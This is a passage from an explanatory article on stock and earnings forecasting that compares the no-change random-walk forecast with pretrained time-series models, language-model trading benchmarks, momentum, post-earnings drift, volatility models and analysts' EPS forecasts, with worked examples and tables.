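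When Li and colleagues gave the same learning method the published characteristics, it earned 3.57% a month, so a weaker method does not explain the difference. The tendency of last month's losers to recover, the strongest short-term pattern in past returns, does not explain it either, because the published set still earned 3.04% without that predictor.

The real-time test may be somewhat too pessimistic. An experienced investor in 1987 would not have treated 18,000 accounting ratios as equally promising, and value investing was already decades old. But smaller sets of ratios built from the more prominent accounting items did no better, so the true figure is probably much closer to 0.95% than to 3.57%.

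### Pretrained time-series models

A time-series foundation model is a neural network trained on a huge collection of series from many fields, so that it can forecast a new series without further training. Given recent history, such as a stock's last 512 daily returns, it produces either a single forecast or a set of possible values with their probabilities.

Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, explain two leading designs. Chronos, from Amazon, divides every return by the average absolute return in the history and sorts the results into numbered bins. If a stock moves 1% a day on average, a 2% rise becomes 2.0 and goes into the bin for that value. Chronos then estimates how likely each bin is to come next, as a language model does with words. Rahimikia and colleagues averaged repeated samples from these probabilities to get a forecast.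 TimesFM, from Google, groups consecutive values into short blocks and predicts the next values directly as numbers, without using bins.

When returns are nearly unpredictable, using the average of n draws from a model's predicted distribution as the forecast adds about 1/n of the return's variance to the squared error. With 100 draws, even a model with perfect probabilities would lose about one percentage point of R², which could be more than any realistic skill would add.

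These models forecast ordinary series such as sales and electricity use well. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares three of them. On GIFT-Eval, a general forecasting benchmark, all three had lower overall errors than every statistical or neural baseline listed. But ordinary series have trends and weekly cycles that continue after people notice them, whereas traders would remove such an obvious cycle from stock prices.

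#### Daily returns on thousands of stocks

Rahimikia and colleagues tested 23 years of next-day forecasts of excess returns, using data from 94 countries and regions. For American stocks, Chronos had an R² of −46.9% relative to a forecast of zero when given only the last five days of data. With 512 days, its R² improved to −1.4%. The next table compares the 512-day version with CatBoost, a conventional method based on decision trees. The portfolios buy the top tenth of stocks and sell the bottom tenth every day. Returns are before trading costs.

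| Model | R² against zero | Return a year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03% | 47.0% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, off the shelf | −1.37% | 20.2% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, further trained on stock returns | −1.89% | about 0% | 0.07 at most |

No model in the table beat the zero forecast, yet CatBoost ranked stocks well enough to earn a very large gross return. Forecasts that are far too large can have a larger squared error than the zero forecast and still put the stocks in the right order. An error that shifts every forecast by the same amount, such as too much optimism about the market, also lowers R² but cancels out between the stocks bought and those sold.

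Training Chronos from scratch on financial data raised its return to 36.8%. A small version of TimesFM, trained on global returns and company characteristics, reached a Sharpe ratio of 7.62, above CatBoost's. The off-the-shelf models' weakness therefore seems to come mainly from their training data, although selecting the best of many configurations always overstates performance.

Trading costs reduce these returns sharply because the portfolio changes daily, and a gross return of 47% a year is only about 0.19% a trading day. Some models kept a positive Sharpe ratio at a cost of 0.2%, but at 0.4% every model in Rahimikia and colleagues' cost tables had a negative one.

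#### Longer forecasts and shorter ones

*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) tested six pretrained models on Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta. The models forecast daily returns up to 20 trading days ahead, between August 2024 and February 2026. They usually beat neural networks trained separately on each stock, but only 16 of 60 combinations of model, stock and type of return had a lower absolute error than a forecast of zero.

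Two results were statistically significant, Chronos on Amazon and Moirai 2.0 on Google, both with p = 0.042. The study reports ten such tests without correcting for their number, and at least two of ten independent tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance about 9% of the time. On Google, Moirai's absolute error was 23% lower than the zero forecast's. For normally distributed returns, that would mean an R² of about 40%, but according to the study, R² values for stock returns are typically below 1%. A quirk of the ten test windows, or a mistake, is a more likely explanation than that much skill.

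*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026) is a stricter test because Upadhyay fixed the rules before opening the test data. It covers futures on the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100, so its results don't apply directly to choosing stocks. Five pretrained models forecast returns 5 to 120 minutes ahead, from January 2025 to spring 2026, with four ways of presenting the past data. None of the 160 combinations had a lower absolute error than a forecast of no change, and the closest was 0.7% worse. The models' predicted price levels had correlations above 0.9996 with the actual ones, but copying the latest price gave an even higher correlation.

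Most of the error came from forecasts of the wrong size. When Upadhyay rescaled the forecasts in earlier data, using the outcomes to choose the best scale, the models did almost as well as a forecast of no change. This suggests the models had lost mostly by making confident predictions from noise. The study could also have missed a weak signal. When Upadhyay planted artificial patterns in the data, even a forecaster who knew the pattern could not pass the test if the pattern was weak.

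### The M6 competition

When researchers design their own tests, readers can suspect them of choosing favourable ones. A public competition avoids this by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. In *M6*, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and colleagues ran for a year from 2022, teams had to forecast 100 stocks and funds and invest in them.

For each of the 100 assets, teams gave the probabilities that the asset's return over the next month would rank in the top fifth, the second fifth and so on. The benchmark gave each fifth a probability of 20%, which is the equivalent of a no-change forecast for rankings because it assumes no knowledge of which assets will do better. The scoring rule penalised probabilities more heavily the further they were from the actual fifth. Lower scores are better, and equal probabilities score 0.16 on average.

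*The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) reports that teams found relative performance hard to forecast and had great difficulty consistently beating the market. It also found only a limited connection between teams' forecasts and their investments.

The scoring rule may explain part of that weak connection, because a team could beat equal probabilities without knowing which assets would rise. A volatile stock often finishes near the top or bottom of the ranking. Suppose its true probabilities of finishing in each fifth are 30%, 15%, 10%, 15% and 30%. A team that submits them will score 0.183 on average, compared with 0.188 for equal probabilities. The lower score is better, but the forecast gives no reason to buy or sell the stock.

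Luck also affected the results, because M6 judged investment performance over a single year, as Kaltsounis, Theodorou and colleagues (2025) note in their study of how consistent the teams were. A Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1, so a team with a respectable true ratio of 0.5 would earn less than Treasury bills in nearly a third of years. One year of profits is therefore weak evidence about any one team. The fact that so many teams had difficulty forecasting is more informative.

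### What language models remember

Language models can use information that the models above cannot, such as news, company filings and executives' remarks. They learn from enormous collections of text, which include years of market reports. A model's "forecast" of a stock's 2021 performance may therefore draw on reports of what actually happened.

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *STOCKBENCH*, asked GPT-5 about Apple's shares in 2021 with web search turned off, and its description of the trend matched what had happened. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish this kind of leak, where the outcome is in the training data, from the older kind, where later information gets into the inputs. Researchers can remove a news article published after the forecast date from a model's inputs, but removing what it learned in training is much harder,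 and telling it to ignore everything after a certain date may not work.

A model can produce an impressive result by remembering very little. If it remembers the market's direction on one day in twenty and guesses on the rest, it will be right 52.5% of the time, which is better than the 52% implied by the best R² in Gu and colleagues' study. Nobody could tell from the hit rate alone whether a model was remembering or forecasting.

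The same concern applies to pretrained time-series models, whose training data may include share prices. Rahimikia and colleagues avoided this in the models they built from scratch by training a new one for each year on earlier data only. A good result on years a model may have seen is weak evidence of forecasting skill, though a poor result is still informative because having seen the data should have helped.

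### Language models as traders

The remedy is to test a language model on dates after the end of its training data. Chen and colleagues' StockBench test ran from 3 March to 30 June 2025. Each model began with $100,000 in cash and could trade 20 large American stocks once a day, using prices, recent news and basic company figures. The benchmark strategy was to invest equal amounts in the 20 stocks on the first day and hold them.

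Buy-and-hold returned 0.4%. Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that most models struggled to beat it, but in their results eight of the thirteen had a higher return. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 had the highest, at 2.5%. Claude 4 Sonnet made 2.2% and GPT-5 made 0.3%, while OpenAI's two open-weight models lost money. Every model also had a smaller worst loss than buy-and-hold.

These gains are too small to show skill. If an agent's return typically differs from the benchmark's by 8 percentage points over a year, chance would typically produce a gap of about 4.6 points over 82 trading days. The eight successes are also not independent, because all the models traded the same stocks on the same news. Chen and colleagues averaged three runs of each model, which reduces the randomness from the model's decisions but not from the market. They also charged no trading costs. In separate tests,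 every model did worse than buy-and-hold from January to April 2025, when prices fell, and better from May to August, when prices rose.

In *LiveOption*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a harder task to eight newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models traded options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, in a replay of 2025. Luo and colleagues chose the models partly for their low cost. The replay limits leakage only for models whose training data end before 2025.

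In one task the models held shares and bought options as insurance against a fall. All eight earned less than buying and holding the same shares, by between 3 and 14 percentage points. In another they sold other investors the right to buy the shares at a higher price, and seven of the eight earned less than buying and holding. Both results are expected in a year when the market rose, because insurance costs money and selling the right to buy gives up large gains. GPT-5.6-Terra lagged furthest in the insurance task but reduced its worst loss the most, by 9 points. A fairer benchmark would have held fewer shares and more cash, to match the strategies' lower risk.

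The short-term tasks are better evidence because the models could bet in either direction. When they traded around companies' earnings announcements, the median trade lost money for all eight models. GPT-5.6-Terra's trades averaged a 0.40% gain, but the uncertainty range included zero. When trading options that expired the same day, three models had slightly positive averages, but all three averages became negative after Luo and colleagues deducted a realistic cost for each trade.

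Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) report in *Foresight Arena* that six leading models traded real money for 57 days in prediction markets, where contracts pay out if an event happens. The models lost between 16% and 31% on the exchange Kalshi, but only about 1% on average on its rival Polymarket. This large gap supports their view that profit is a poor measure of forecasting skill.

These results describe particular models in particular months, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the results do not set a limit on what language models can do. New models are hard to evaluate because each has only a short history after its training data end. Detecting a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 over the benchmark with a t-statistic of 2 takes 16 years of returns, and developers replace their models within months.

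Researchers could detect forecasting skill much sooner by scoring forecasts on many stocks than by tracking one portfolio. Suppose a model's daily forecasts have a correlation of 0.02 with returns, after removing the movements that all stocks share. With 20 stocks over 82 days, as in StockBench, the expected t-statistic is about 0.8. With 3,000 stocks over the same period, it would be nearly 10 if the remaining movements were independent, and the correlation would probably still be detectable if they were not.

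## When a no-change price forecast loses

A no-change forecast has the lowest expected squared error only if the expected price change is zero. Share prices usually drift upwards, and their recent changes sometimes contain a faint pattern. Whether a forecaster can use either to forecast more accurately depends mainly on the horizon and the amount of data.

### Drift

Suppose the log of a price rises by μ a year on average, with a standard deviation of σ around that average. If yearly changes are uncorrelated, the expected rise over h years is μh and the noise has a variance of σ²h. The no-change forecast misses both:

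no-change mean squared error = σ²h + μ²h²

A forecaster who knows the drift has an expected squared error of σ²h, where h is the horizon. A no-change forecast adds a drift term, μ²h², which grows with the square of the horizon, while the noise grows only in proportion to it. With μ = 7% and σ = 16%, fairly close to Nau's figures for the S&P 500, knowing the drift reduces the squared error by less than 0.1% at one day, 16% at one year and 66% at ten years.

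A real forecaster has to estimate μ. The average change over the past N years has an error variance of σ²/N, and a forecast for h years ahead multiplies the error by h:

mean squared error with estimated drift = σ²h + σ²h²/N

This is smaller than the no-change error only if N > (σ/μ)², the same condition as for a single stock's past mean return. The horizon cancels out, so beating the no-change forecast takes the same amount of data a day ahead as a decade ahead. The threshold is about 5 years for this index, compared with decades for a typical single stock. The table shows how much lower each index forecast's squared error is than the no-change forecast's.

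| Horizon | Drift known | Drift estimated from 20 years | Drift estimated from 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.08% | 0.06% | −0.02% |
| 1 year | 16% | 12% | −5% |
| 10 years | 66% | 49% | −20% |

These are averages over many possible histories, and the one that happened can mislead. Nau points out that ten years of S&P 500 data starting in late 1999 would have given a negative drift, and so a forecast that prices would keep falling indefinitely. He suggests also relying on theory, since a stock index should grow at least as fast as the safe interest rate. Strictly, this applies to price growth plus dividends. With a bill rate of 4%, an equity premium of 5% and a dividend yield of 2%, the price drift would be 7%.

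The drift probably also changes over time. It seems to be higher in recessions, when most of the gains from forecasting the market occur, and lower when shares are very expensive.

### Patterns in past changes

Even without drift, the no-change forecast loses if one change helps to predict the next. Lo and MacKinlay's variance-ratio test looks for this by comparing returns over different periods:

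VR(q) = variance of q-week returns ÷ (q × variance of one-week returns)

If rises tend to follow rises, and falls follow falls, the weekly moves reinforce each other and the ratio is above one. If moves tend to reverse, it is below one. With ρ(k) for the correlation between returns k weeks apart, the ratio is approximately

VR(q) = 1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/q) × ρ(k), for k = 1 to q − 1

For two-week returns, the variance ratio is 1 + ρ(1), where ρ(1) is the correlation between one week's return and the next. Lo and MacKinlay's standard error allows for changing volatility, so a few turbulent years alone can't make the test reject the random walk.

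Lo and MacKinlay's 1988 study covered 1,216 weeks, from September 1962 to December 1985. For an index with equal amounts in every stock, the variance of two-week returns was 1.30 times what a random walk implies. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.30 between one week's return and the next, or an R² of about 9%, which is very large for return forecasting. The correlation was 0.42 for the smallest fifth of companies and 0.14 for the largest fifth. Most of the evidence against a random walk disappeared when Lo and MacKinlay started from four-week returns instead of weekly ones.

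For individual stocks, by contrast, the correlation between one week's return and the next averaged −0.03. An index can be predictable even when its member stocks are not, because its correlation also depends on how each stock's return this week relates to other stocks' returns next week, and those relationships must have been positive on average.

Stale prices can create such links artificially. Suppose good news arrives on Monday afternoon. Large companies' shares trade and rise at once, but a small company's shares may have last traded on Monday morning. Their recorded price rises only when they next trade, on Tuesday or later, so an index of recorded prices seems to rise in two predictable steps. After the news, no investor could have bought the small company's shares at Monday's recorded price.

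Lo and MacKinlay estimated how much of the pattern this could explain. If 10% of stocks fail to trade on a given day, the resulting weekly correlation is only 2.1%. Even if half fail to trade, which they call quite unrealistic, it is 17%, still well short of the observed 30%. So small companies' prices probably did respond slowly to news.

*Market Liquidity, Capitalization and the Random Walk Behavior of Stock Prices* (Yilmaz, 2004) extended the test to September 2003 and found that prices moved closer to a random walk as companies got larger and their shares easier to trade. A no-change forecast is therefore weakest for small-company indices over about a week, where trading on a better forecast is also expensive.

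### Momentum

Momentum is the tendency of stocks that have recently done better than others to keep doing so. In 1993, Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman ranked American stocks by their returns over the past three to twelve months, bought the top tenth, sold the bottom tenth short and held the positions for another three to twelve months. Every combination of ranking and holding period was profitable. In *Momentum*, a survey of later work, Wiest (2022) reports an average gain of 0.95% a month for Jegadeesh and Titman's sample, which ended in 1989, and 0.41% a month for American stocks from late 1990 to 2021.

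These returns imply very little accuracy in forecasting any single stock. By the arithmetic in the previous section, a gap of 0.95% a month between the top and bottom tenths corresponds to an R² of about 0.03%, and a gap of 0.41% to less than 0.01%. The no-change forecast does lose, but by so little that the loss can be detected only by averaging over hundreds of stocks.

Economists disagree about the cause of momentum. If investors respond too slowly to good news, the price will keep rising for some months until it fully reflects the news. If they chase recent winners instead, the price will go too high and later fall back. The second explanation fits a result from the 1993 study, cited in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026). One version of the strategy gained 9.5% over twelve months and then lost more than half of that gain over the next 24. Wiest also describes risk-based explanations.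 Momentum can lose heavily when markets rebound after a long fall, so its average return may partly compensate investors for that risk.

Ranking stocks by past returns can also be profitable without any pattern in their price changes, because a stock with high drift tends to have high returns both before and after the ranking date. This matters for time-series momentum, which is closer to a test of the no-change forecast because it compares an asset only with its own past. A 2012 study found that buying assets after a positive year and selling them after a negative one made significant profits on 52 of 58 futures and currencies. But Wiest notes that when Huang and colleagues later tested 55 assets one at a time, the past year's return was a significant predictor for only eight at the 10% level, compared with the five or six expected by chance. A rule that used each asset's long-run average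 return made similar profits, so much of the apparent momentum may be drift.

The most recent evidence is weaker still. *Idiosyncratic Market Effects in Global Time Series Momentum* (2026) finds Sharpe ratios of roughly zero to 0.2 for models that use an asset's return over the past month. The ratios are much lower in the latest decade than in the 1990s and early 2000s.

### Drift after earnings announcements

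For decades, share prices kept rising for weeks after companies reported earnings above the analyst consensus, and kept falling after bad news. A no-change forecast made the day after an announcement was therefore too low after good news and too high after bad news. The price should have moved to a new level immediately and then been as unpredictable as before.

Martineau, in *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift* (2022), measured how this changed. He expressed each earnings surprise as a percentage of the share price, sorted the surprises into ten groups from worst to best, and compared each stock's return with that of similar companies. The table shows how much the return rose with each step up the ten groups. Microcaps are companies smaller than 80% of those on the New York Stock Exchange. An asterisk marks results that were not significant at the 5% level.

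| Period | Larger companies, at the announcement | Larger companies, days 2 to 60 | Microcaps, days 2 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1990 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1991–1995 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1996–2000 | 0.6% | 0.1%* | 0.4% |
| 2001–2005 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 2006–2010 | 1.2% | −0.1%* | 0.3% |
| 2011–2015 | 1.1% | 0.0%* | 0.3% |
| 2016–2019 | 1.2% | −0.2% | 0.2%* |

The worst and best surprises are nine steps apart, so in the late 1980s the later returns of these two groups differed by about 2.7%. Among larger companies this drift has disappeared since 2006, while the immediate reaction has become six times as large. Prices now seem to make on the first day the adjustment that used to take three months.

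Two papers accepted for publication in 2025 nevertheless reported that the drift persisted. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Post-Earnings Announcement Drift a Thing?*, the finance professor Avanidhar Subrahmanyam recalculated one of the results for 2001 to 2024. The t-statistic was 2.18 for all stocks but 1.43 without microcaps. Together with Martineau's estimates, the lower figure makes a large drift outside microcaps unlikely, though it doesn't prove that there is none.

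Some information takes time to reach prices. In *Measuring What is Repeated and Novel in Earnings Disclosures Using Optimal Transport*, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026) studied about 100,000 announcements from 2009 to 2023. They matched the paragraphs of each press release with the questions and answers in the company's call with analysts, then used a language model to turn the unmatched passages into a return forecast. The earnings surprise no longer predicted returns over the next three months. For companies above microcap size, a one-standard-deviation increase in the forecast from the call's new material was followed by an extra return of 0.22%. But the regression explained only 0.03% of the variation in returns, and the forecast was one of several text measures they tried.

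### Seconds and minutes

Stock prices now react to earnings so fast that daily data can miss the move. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024), in *Warp Speed Price Moves*, examined every trade and quote after announcements by 50 heavily traded American companies from 2008 to 2020. A rule that bought after good surprises, sold short after bad ones and closed the position at 6:30 that evening made 1.80% per trade if the investor got the first price after the news.

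That price was rarely available. A buyer has to pay the lowest price any seller will accept, which is above the highest price any buyer is offering. The gap is the bid-ask spread. When Christensen and colleagues included the spread, the gain fell to 0.72%, and a five-second delay reduced it to 0.41%. With longer delays, the gain was not significant. From 2016 onwards, the spread alone eliminated any significant profit.

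Prices are also predictable over a few seconds on ordinary days. In *How and When are High-Frequency Stock Returns Predictable?*, Aït-Sahalia, Fan and colleagues (2022) used machine learning on two years of trades and quotes for 101 large American stocks. For the typical stock, the out-of-sample R² for the next five seconds was 10.5%, about 26 times the best monthly R² in Gu and colleagues' study. The models predicted the direction correctly 64% of the time, but this advantage disappeared within five minutes.

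Very short-term price moves can be predictable partly because of how orders are placed and filled. An exchange keeps a list of waiting orders, called the order book. If buyers want 10,000 shares at the best available price and sellers offer only 500, a few more purchases will use up the 500 and push the price higher. Large investors also split their orders into many small ones, so one purchase often follows another. *The Short-Term Predictability of Returns in Order Book Markets* (2022) finds that neural networks could predict returns for most of the ten stocks it studied up to about 50 order book changes ahead.

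An R² of 10.5% is hard to profit from here because prices move so little in five seconds. If a $100 share has a daily standard deviation of 1.5%, its five-second standard deviation is about 2.2 cents. The typical predicted move is only 0.7 cents, which is less than the cost of buying and immediately selling at a one-cent spread. The forecasts are more useful to firms that earn the spread by quoting prices to others, and to investors timing a trade they already plan to make. Speed also matters, because about 80% of the predictability came from the latest 10 milliseconds of data.

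Weaker patterns may last longer within the day. *Intraday Momentum* reports that the return in the first half-hour of trading predicts the return in the last half-hour, with an out-of-sample R² of 1.2%.

### The range of possible prices

Many users of a forecast need a range as well as a single number. A bank, for example, may want to know how much it could lose by tomorrow. The simplest random walk gives a range by assuming that every day has the same variance. This assumption is clearly wrong, because large moves, up or down, tend to follow other large moves, a pattern called volatility clustering.

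In Nau's example, daily changes in the dollar-euro exchange rate from 1999 to August 2009 had no significant correlation with earlier changes, so the best forecast for four weeks ahead was the latest value, 1.418. The 95% range around that forecast was 1.350 to 1.486 using the volatility of the whole decade. Using only data from 2008 onwards, which included the financial crisis, the range was about 65% wider, from 1.306 to 1.530.

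The standard model of clustering, called GARCH, updates the variance every day:

variance(t+1) = ω + α × e(t)² + β × variance(t)

Here e(t) is the latest unexpected return, and ω, α and β are constants the forecaster estimates. With ω = 0.02, α = 0.08, β = 0.90 and returns in per cent, the normal daily standard deviation is 1%. After a fall of 4% on a day of normal volatility, the next day's variance is 0.02 + 0.08 × 16 + 0.90 × 1 = 2.20. The standard deviation rises to 1.48%, and the 95% range widens from about ±2.0% to ±2.9%. The centre of the range is still the latest price. If no further shocks arrive, half of the extra variance disappears in about 34 trading days.

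A model that forecasts volatility can beat the random walk without improving its central forecast. Suppose half of all days have a standard deviation of 0.5% and half have one of 1.5%, and the model correctly predicts which kind is coming. A random walk with constant variance assumes a standard deviation of 1.12% every day. The two have the same mean squared error, because both forecast the latest price. But the random walk's 95% range, ±2.2%, contains practically every return on calm days and only 86% on turbulent ones.

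Mean squared error doesn't reflect this difference, so researchers score the whole forecast distribution, usually by the logarithm of the probability density it assigned to the actual outcome. In this example, the volatility model scores 0.26 higher on average, meaning it assigned about 29% more density to the actual returns.

Volatility is far easier to forecast than returns. *Latent Continuum of Regimes in Limit Order Book Dynamics* (2026) reports an out-of-sample R² of 0.68 for volatility 30 seconds ahead and 0.75 for 60 seconds ahead. Assuming that volatility would stay at its latest level achieved 0.57 and 0.68, respectively. A no-change forecast is therefore a demanding benchmark for volatility too, and a new volatility model should beat it.

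### Costs and decay after publication

A no-change forecast loses when another forecast is more accurate, even if nobody can profit from the better one. The lack of profit is often cited in the no-change forecast's defence, but it is a reasonable argument for market efficiency, not for the forecast's accuracy. Profitable patterns are less likely to last, because traders who exploit them tend to remove them.

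In *Liquidity and Post Earnings Announcement Drift*, Chordia, Goyal and colleagues show how trading costs can preserve the tendency of stock prices to keep moving in the direction of an earnings surprise. Buying stocks with good surprises and selling those with bad ones earned 0.04% a month among the easiest stocks to trade and 2.43% among the hardest. They estimated that trading costs would have consumed 70% to 100% of the profits on paper. The drift could survive among the hardest-to-trade stocks because traders had little to gain, after costs, from exploiting it.

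Patterns that are cheaper to trade fade once investors learn of them. McLean and Pontiff (2016), cited in Chen and Welch's *What Useful Alphas?* (2026), found that returns from published patterns fell by roughly half after publication. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because researchers are more likely to publish a pattern whose past returns were lucky.

Chen and Welch examined about 200 published ways of ranking stocks. The table shows the median monthly return, before trading costs, from buying the favoured stocks and selling the others.

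| Stocks | Through 2005 | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.48% | 0.19% |
| Excluding microcaps | 0.26% | 0.07% |

A return of 0.07% a month is less than 1% a year. Chen and Welch estimate that a typical strategy would spend about 0.20% a month on trading if each purchase or sale cost 0.25% of the stock's price. Momentum was among the groups with essentially no return left outside microcaps, although two variants based on seasonal patterns still earned about 0.5% a month.

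Even the best surviving patterns may have done well by chance. If none of the patterns worked, their t-statistics would still vary by chance, with a variance of about 1. The actual variance outside microcaps was 1.09, so only about 8% of the differences between patterns seem to be real. Adjusting for this reduces the highest return from 0.66% a month to about 0.06%. The adjustment depends on an estimated variance, and Chen and Welch don't test strategies that combine many patterns or change over time.

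Drift and volatility clustering should last longer, because neither depends on a pricing mistake that traders could correct. Drift is largely compensation for risk. Volatility clustering can help a trader predict a turbulent week, but not whether the share will rise or fall. The trader could buy options, which are worth more when large moves are likely, but their prices will usually have risen already.

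## Analysts' earnings forecasts compared with last year's earnings

A no-change forecast of annual earnings assumes that a company's next earnings per share will equal its last. Samuelson's argument about prices doesn't extend to earnings, but researchers adopted the forecast because they found very little in past annual earnings that would make it more accurate.

### Why annual earnings look like a random walk

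Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues (2010), in *A re-examination of analysts’ superiority over time-series forecasts of annual earnings*, trace the random-walk view of annual earnings to Little's *Higgledy Piggledy Growth* (1962) and a 1972 paper by Ball and Watts, which found that earnings came close to a random walk. Later in the 1970s, other researchers tried models that estimate from a company's history how each year's earnings depend on those of earlier years, but these did no better than repeating the last figure. In 1993, the accounting researcher Lawrence Brown described the matter as "pretty much resolved by the late 1970s".

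A random walk fits well if most changes in earnings last. Suppose a company wins a customer who adds $1 to its EPS every year. EPS rises from $5 to $6 and stays there, so the no-change forecast is wrong for only one year. If the extra $1 comes from selling a building, EPS falls back to $5 the following year and the forecast is wrong twice. Bradshaw and colleagues found only a very small tendency for changes in annual EPS to reverse. A more elaborate model can therefore improve the forecast only slightly, and estimating its coefficients may require ten to twenty years of a company's earnings. Adding drift improved the forecasts in some of the early tests but not in others.

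Quarterly earnings need a different version of the no-change forecast because many businesses are seasonal. A toy maker might earn $0.20, $0.30, $0.25 and $1.25 a share in the four quarters of a year. After Christmas, a simple no-change forecast would predict another $1.25 for the next quarter, but the company will probably earn about $0.20. The seasonal random walk instead repeats the figure from the same quarter a year earlier. Annual earnings cover all four quarters, so they don't need this adjustment.

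### How a consensus is compiled and dated

Most studies take the consensus from I/B/E/S, a database that collects analysts' forecasts and summarises them for each company every month. It has forecasts for the current financial year and the next one, and usually a long-term growth rate. Few analysts publish an EPS forecast for the third year, so researchers often construct one:

third-year forecast = second-year forecast × (1 + long-term growth rate)

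With a second-year forecast of $6.00 and a growth rate of 12%, the third-year forecast is $6.72.

Forecasts and results also have to measure the same thing. Analysts usually leave out special items such as the sale of a building, and I/B/E/S removes these items from the results it records. Comparing forecasts with a company's official EPS would penalise analysts for missing items they weren't trying to predict. EPS also has to be adjusted for share splits. If a company splits each share in two, last year's EPS of $5.00 becomes $2.50.

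The date of the consensus matters because analysts keep learning during the year. If a company announces its 2005 earnings in February 2006, analysts in March 2005 have only just seen the results for 2004. By January 2006, they have seen results for three of the four quarters of 2005. A consensus can also mix new forecasts with older ones, because analysts don't all update in the same month, and it may contain very few forecasts. In Bradshaw and colleagues' data, the median company had five analysts and a quarter of companies had no more than two.

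### The early contests

In 1978, Brown and Rozeff compared forecasts from the investment research firm Value Line with those from three statistical models, using 50 companies and the years 1972 to 1975. Value Line's analysts were more accurate overall. Collins and Hopwood, Fried and Givoly, and Hopwood and McKeown later made similar comparisons. The table shows average forecast errors as a percentage of actual EPS, as reported in Bradshaw and colleagues' survey of this work.

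| Study | Companies | Forecast made | Analysts | Statistical forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and Hopwood (1980) | 50 | Four quarters ahead | 31.7% | 32.9% (best of the models tested) |
| Fried and Givoly (1982) | 424 | Eight months before year-end | 16.4% | 20.3% (random walk) |
| Hopwood and McKeown (1982) | 258 | Four quarters ahead | 22.5% | 26.1% (random walk) |

Analysts forecast earnings more accurately each time, though not by much. In Fried and Givoly's study, the better statistical forecast, a random walk with a growth term, had an error of 19.3%, about three percentage points higher than the analysts' error.

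Analysts beat statistical models for two reasons, according to *Security Analyst Superiority Relative to Univariate Time-Series Models in Forecasting Quarterly Earnings* (Brown, Hagerman and colleagues, 2014), a 1980s study that appeared online much later. They make better use of the information available at the time of the statistical forecast (a contemporaneous advantage), and they have newer information (a timing advantage). Suppose a company reports an EPS of $5.00 in February and an analyst forecasts $5.50 in June. The analyst may have known in February that a new factory was about to open, which a model using only past earnings would miss, and may also have read the first-quarter results in April. An investor benefits from either advantage, but a timing advantage shows only that the statistical forecast was out of date.

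Analysts' lead also varied between companies. *An Information Interpretation of Financial Analyst Superiority in Forecasting Earnings*, by Brown, Richardson and Schwager (1987), found that the lead was larger for big companies and for those whose analysts agreed with one another. The early samples consisted mostly of large, stable companies with at least ten years of earnings, so analysts were likely to do well in them.

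A recent quarterly test was less favourable to analysts. Li, Yu and Liu (2022), in *A re-examination of analysts versus time-series extrapolation of quarterly earnings*, added a trend to the seasonal random walk:

next quarter's forecast = same quarter last year + latest quarter's change from a year earlier

If the toy maker's Christmas earnings rose from $1.15 to $1.25, the forecast for the next quarter is $0.20 + $0.10 = $0.30. The analyst consensus was closer than this rule more often than not, but its average absolute error was larger. For example, if analysts are closer by one cent in six cases out of ten and further away by three cents in the other four, they win 60% of the time but have a larger average error. Which method looks better can therefore depend on whether forecasts are judged by win rate or average error.

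### Accuracy from one month to three years ahead

Bradshaw and colleagues tested analysts' advantage over last year's earnings on a much broader sample, from 1983 to 2008. They required only a forecast, a share price, sales figures and positive earnings per share in the starting year. Their one-year forecasts cover 10,919 companies and about 77,000 company-years. Requiring ten years of past earnings, as Fried and Givoly did, would have removed more than 60% of the observations.

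They also changed how errors are scaled. Most early studies divided the error by actual EPS, which produces enormous percentages when EPS is close to zero. A forecast of $0.50 for a company that earns $0.05 has an error of 900%. Several of the studies dealt with this by counting any error above 100% as 100%, which made little difference for large companies a few months ahead. In the broader sample, however, 32% of analysts' errors and 26% of the random walk's were above 100% at thirty-five months. Capping so many errors would have hidden many of the worst forecasts. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore divided by the share price:

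analysts' lead = (|random-walk forecast − actual EPS| − |consensus − actual EPS|) ÷ share price

If a $100 share had EPS of $5.00 last year and analysts' consensus forecast for this year was $5.50, but actual EPS was $5.40, last year's figure was off by $0.40 and the consensus by $0.10. The analysts' error was smaller by $0.30, or 0.30% of the share price.

For forecasts one, two and three years ahead, the random-walk forecast is the EPS from one, two and three years before the target year, respectively. In the earlier example, forecasts of 2005 EPS made from March 2003 to February 2004 use the 2002 EPS, those made from March 2004 to February 2005 use the 2003 EPS, and those made from March 2005 onwards use the 2004 EPS.

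The next table shows analysts' average lead over the random walk in the 2010 draft. In the last column, the random walk uses earnings from the latest four quarters instead of the last full year. Negative figures mean the random walk was more accurate.

| Months before announcement | EPS used by the annual random walk | Analysts' lead over last annual EPS | Analysts' lead over latest four quarters |
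|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One year earlier | 2.67% | 0.61% |
| 6 | One year earlier | 1.47% | 0.62% |
| 11 | One year earlier | 0.35% | 0.46% |
| 12 | Two years earlier | 1.34% | 0.60% |
| 23 | Two years earlier | −0.14% | −0.03% |
| 24 | Three years earlier | 0.66% | 0.12% |
| 35 | Three years earlier | −0.41% | −0.26% |

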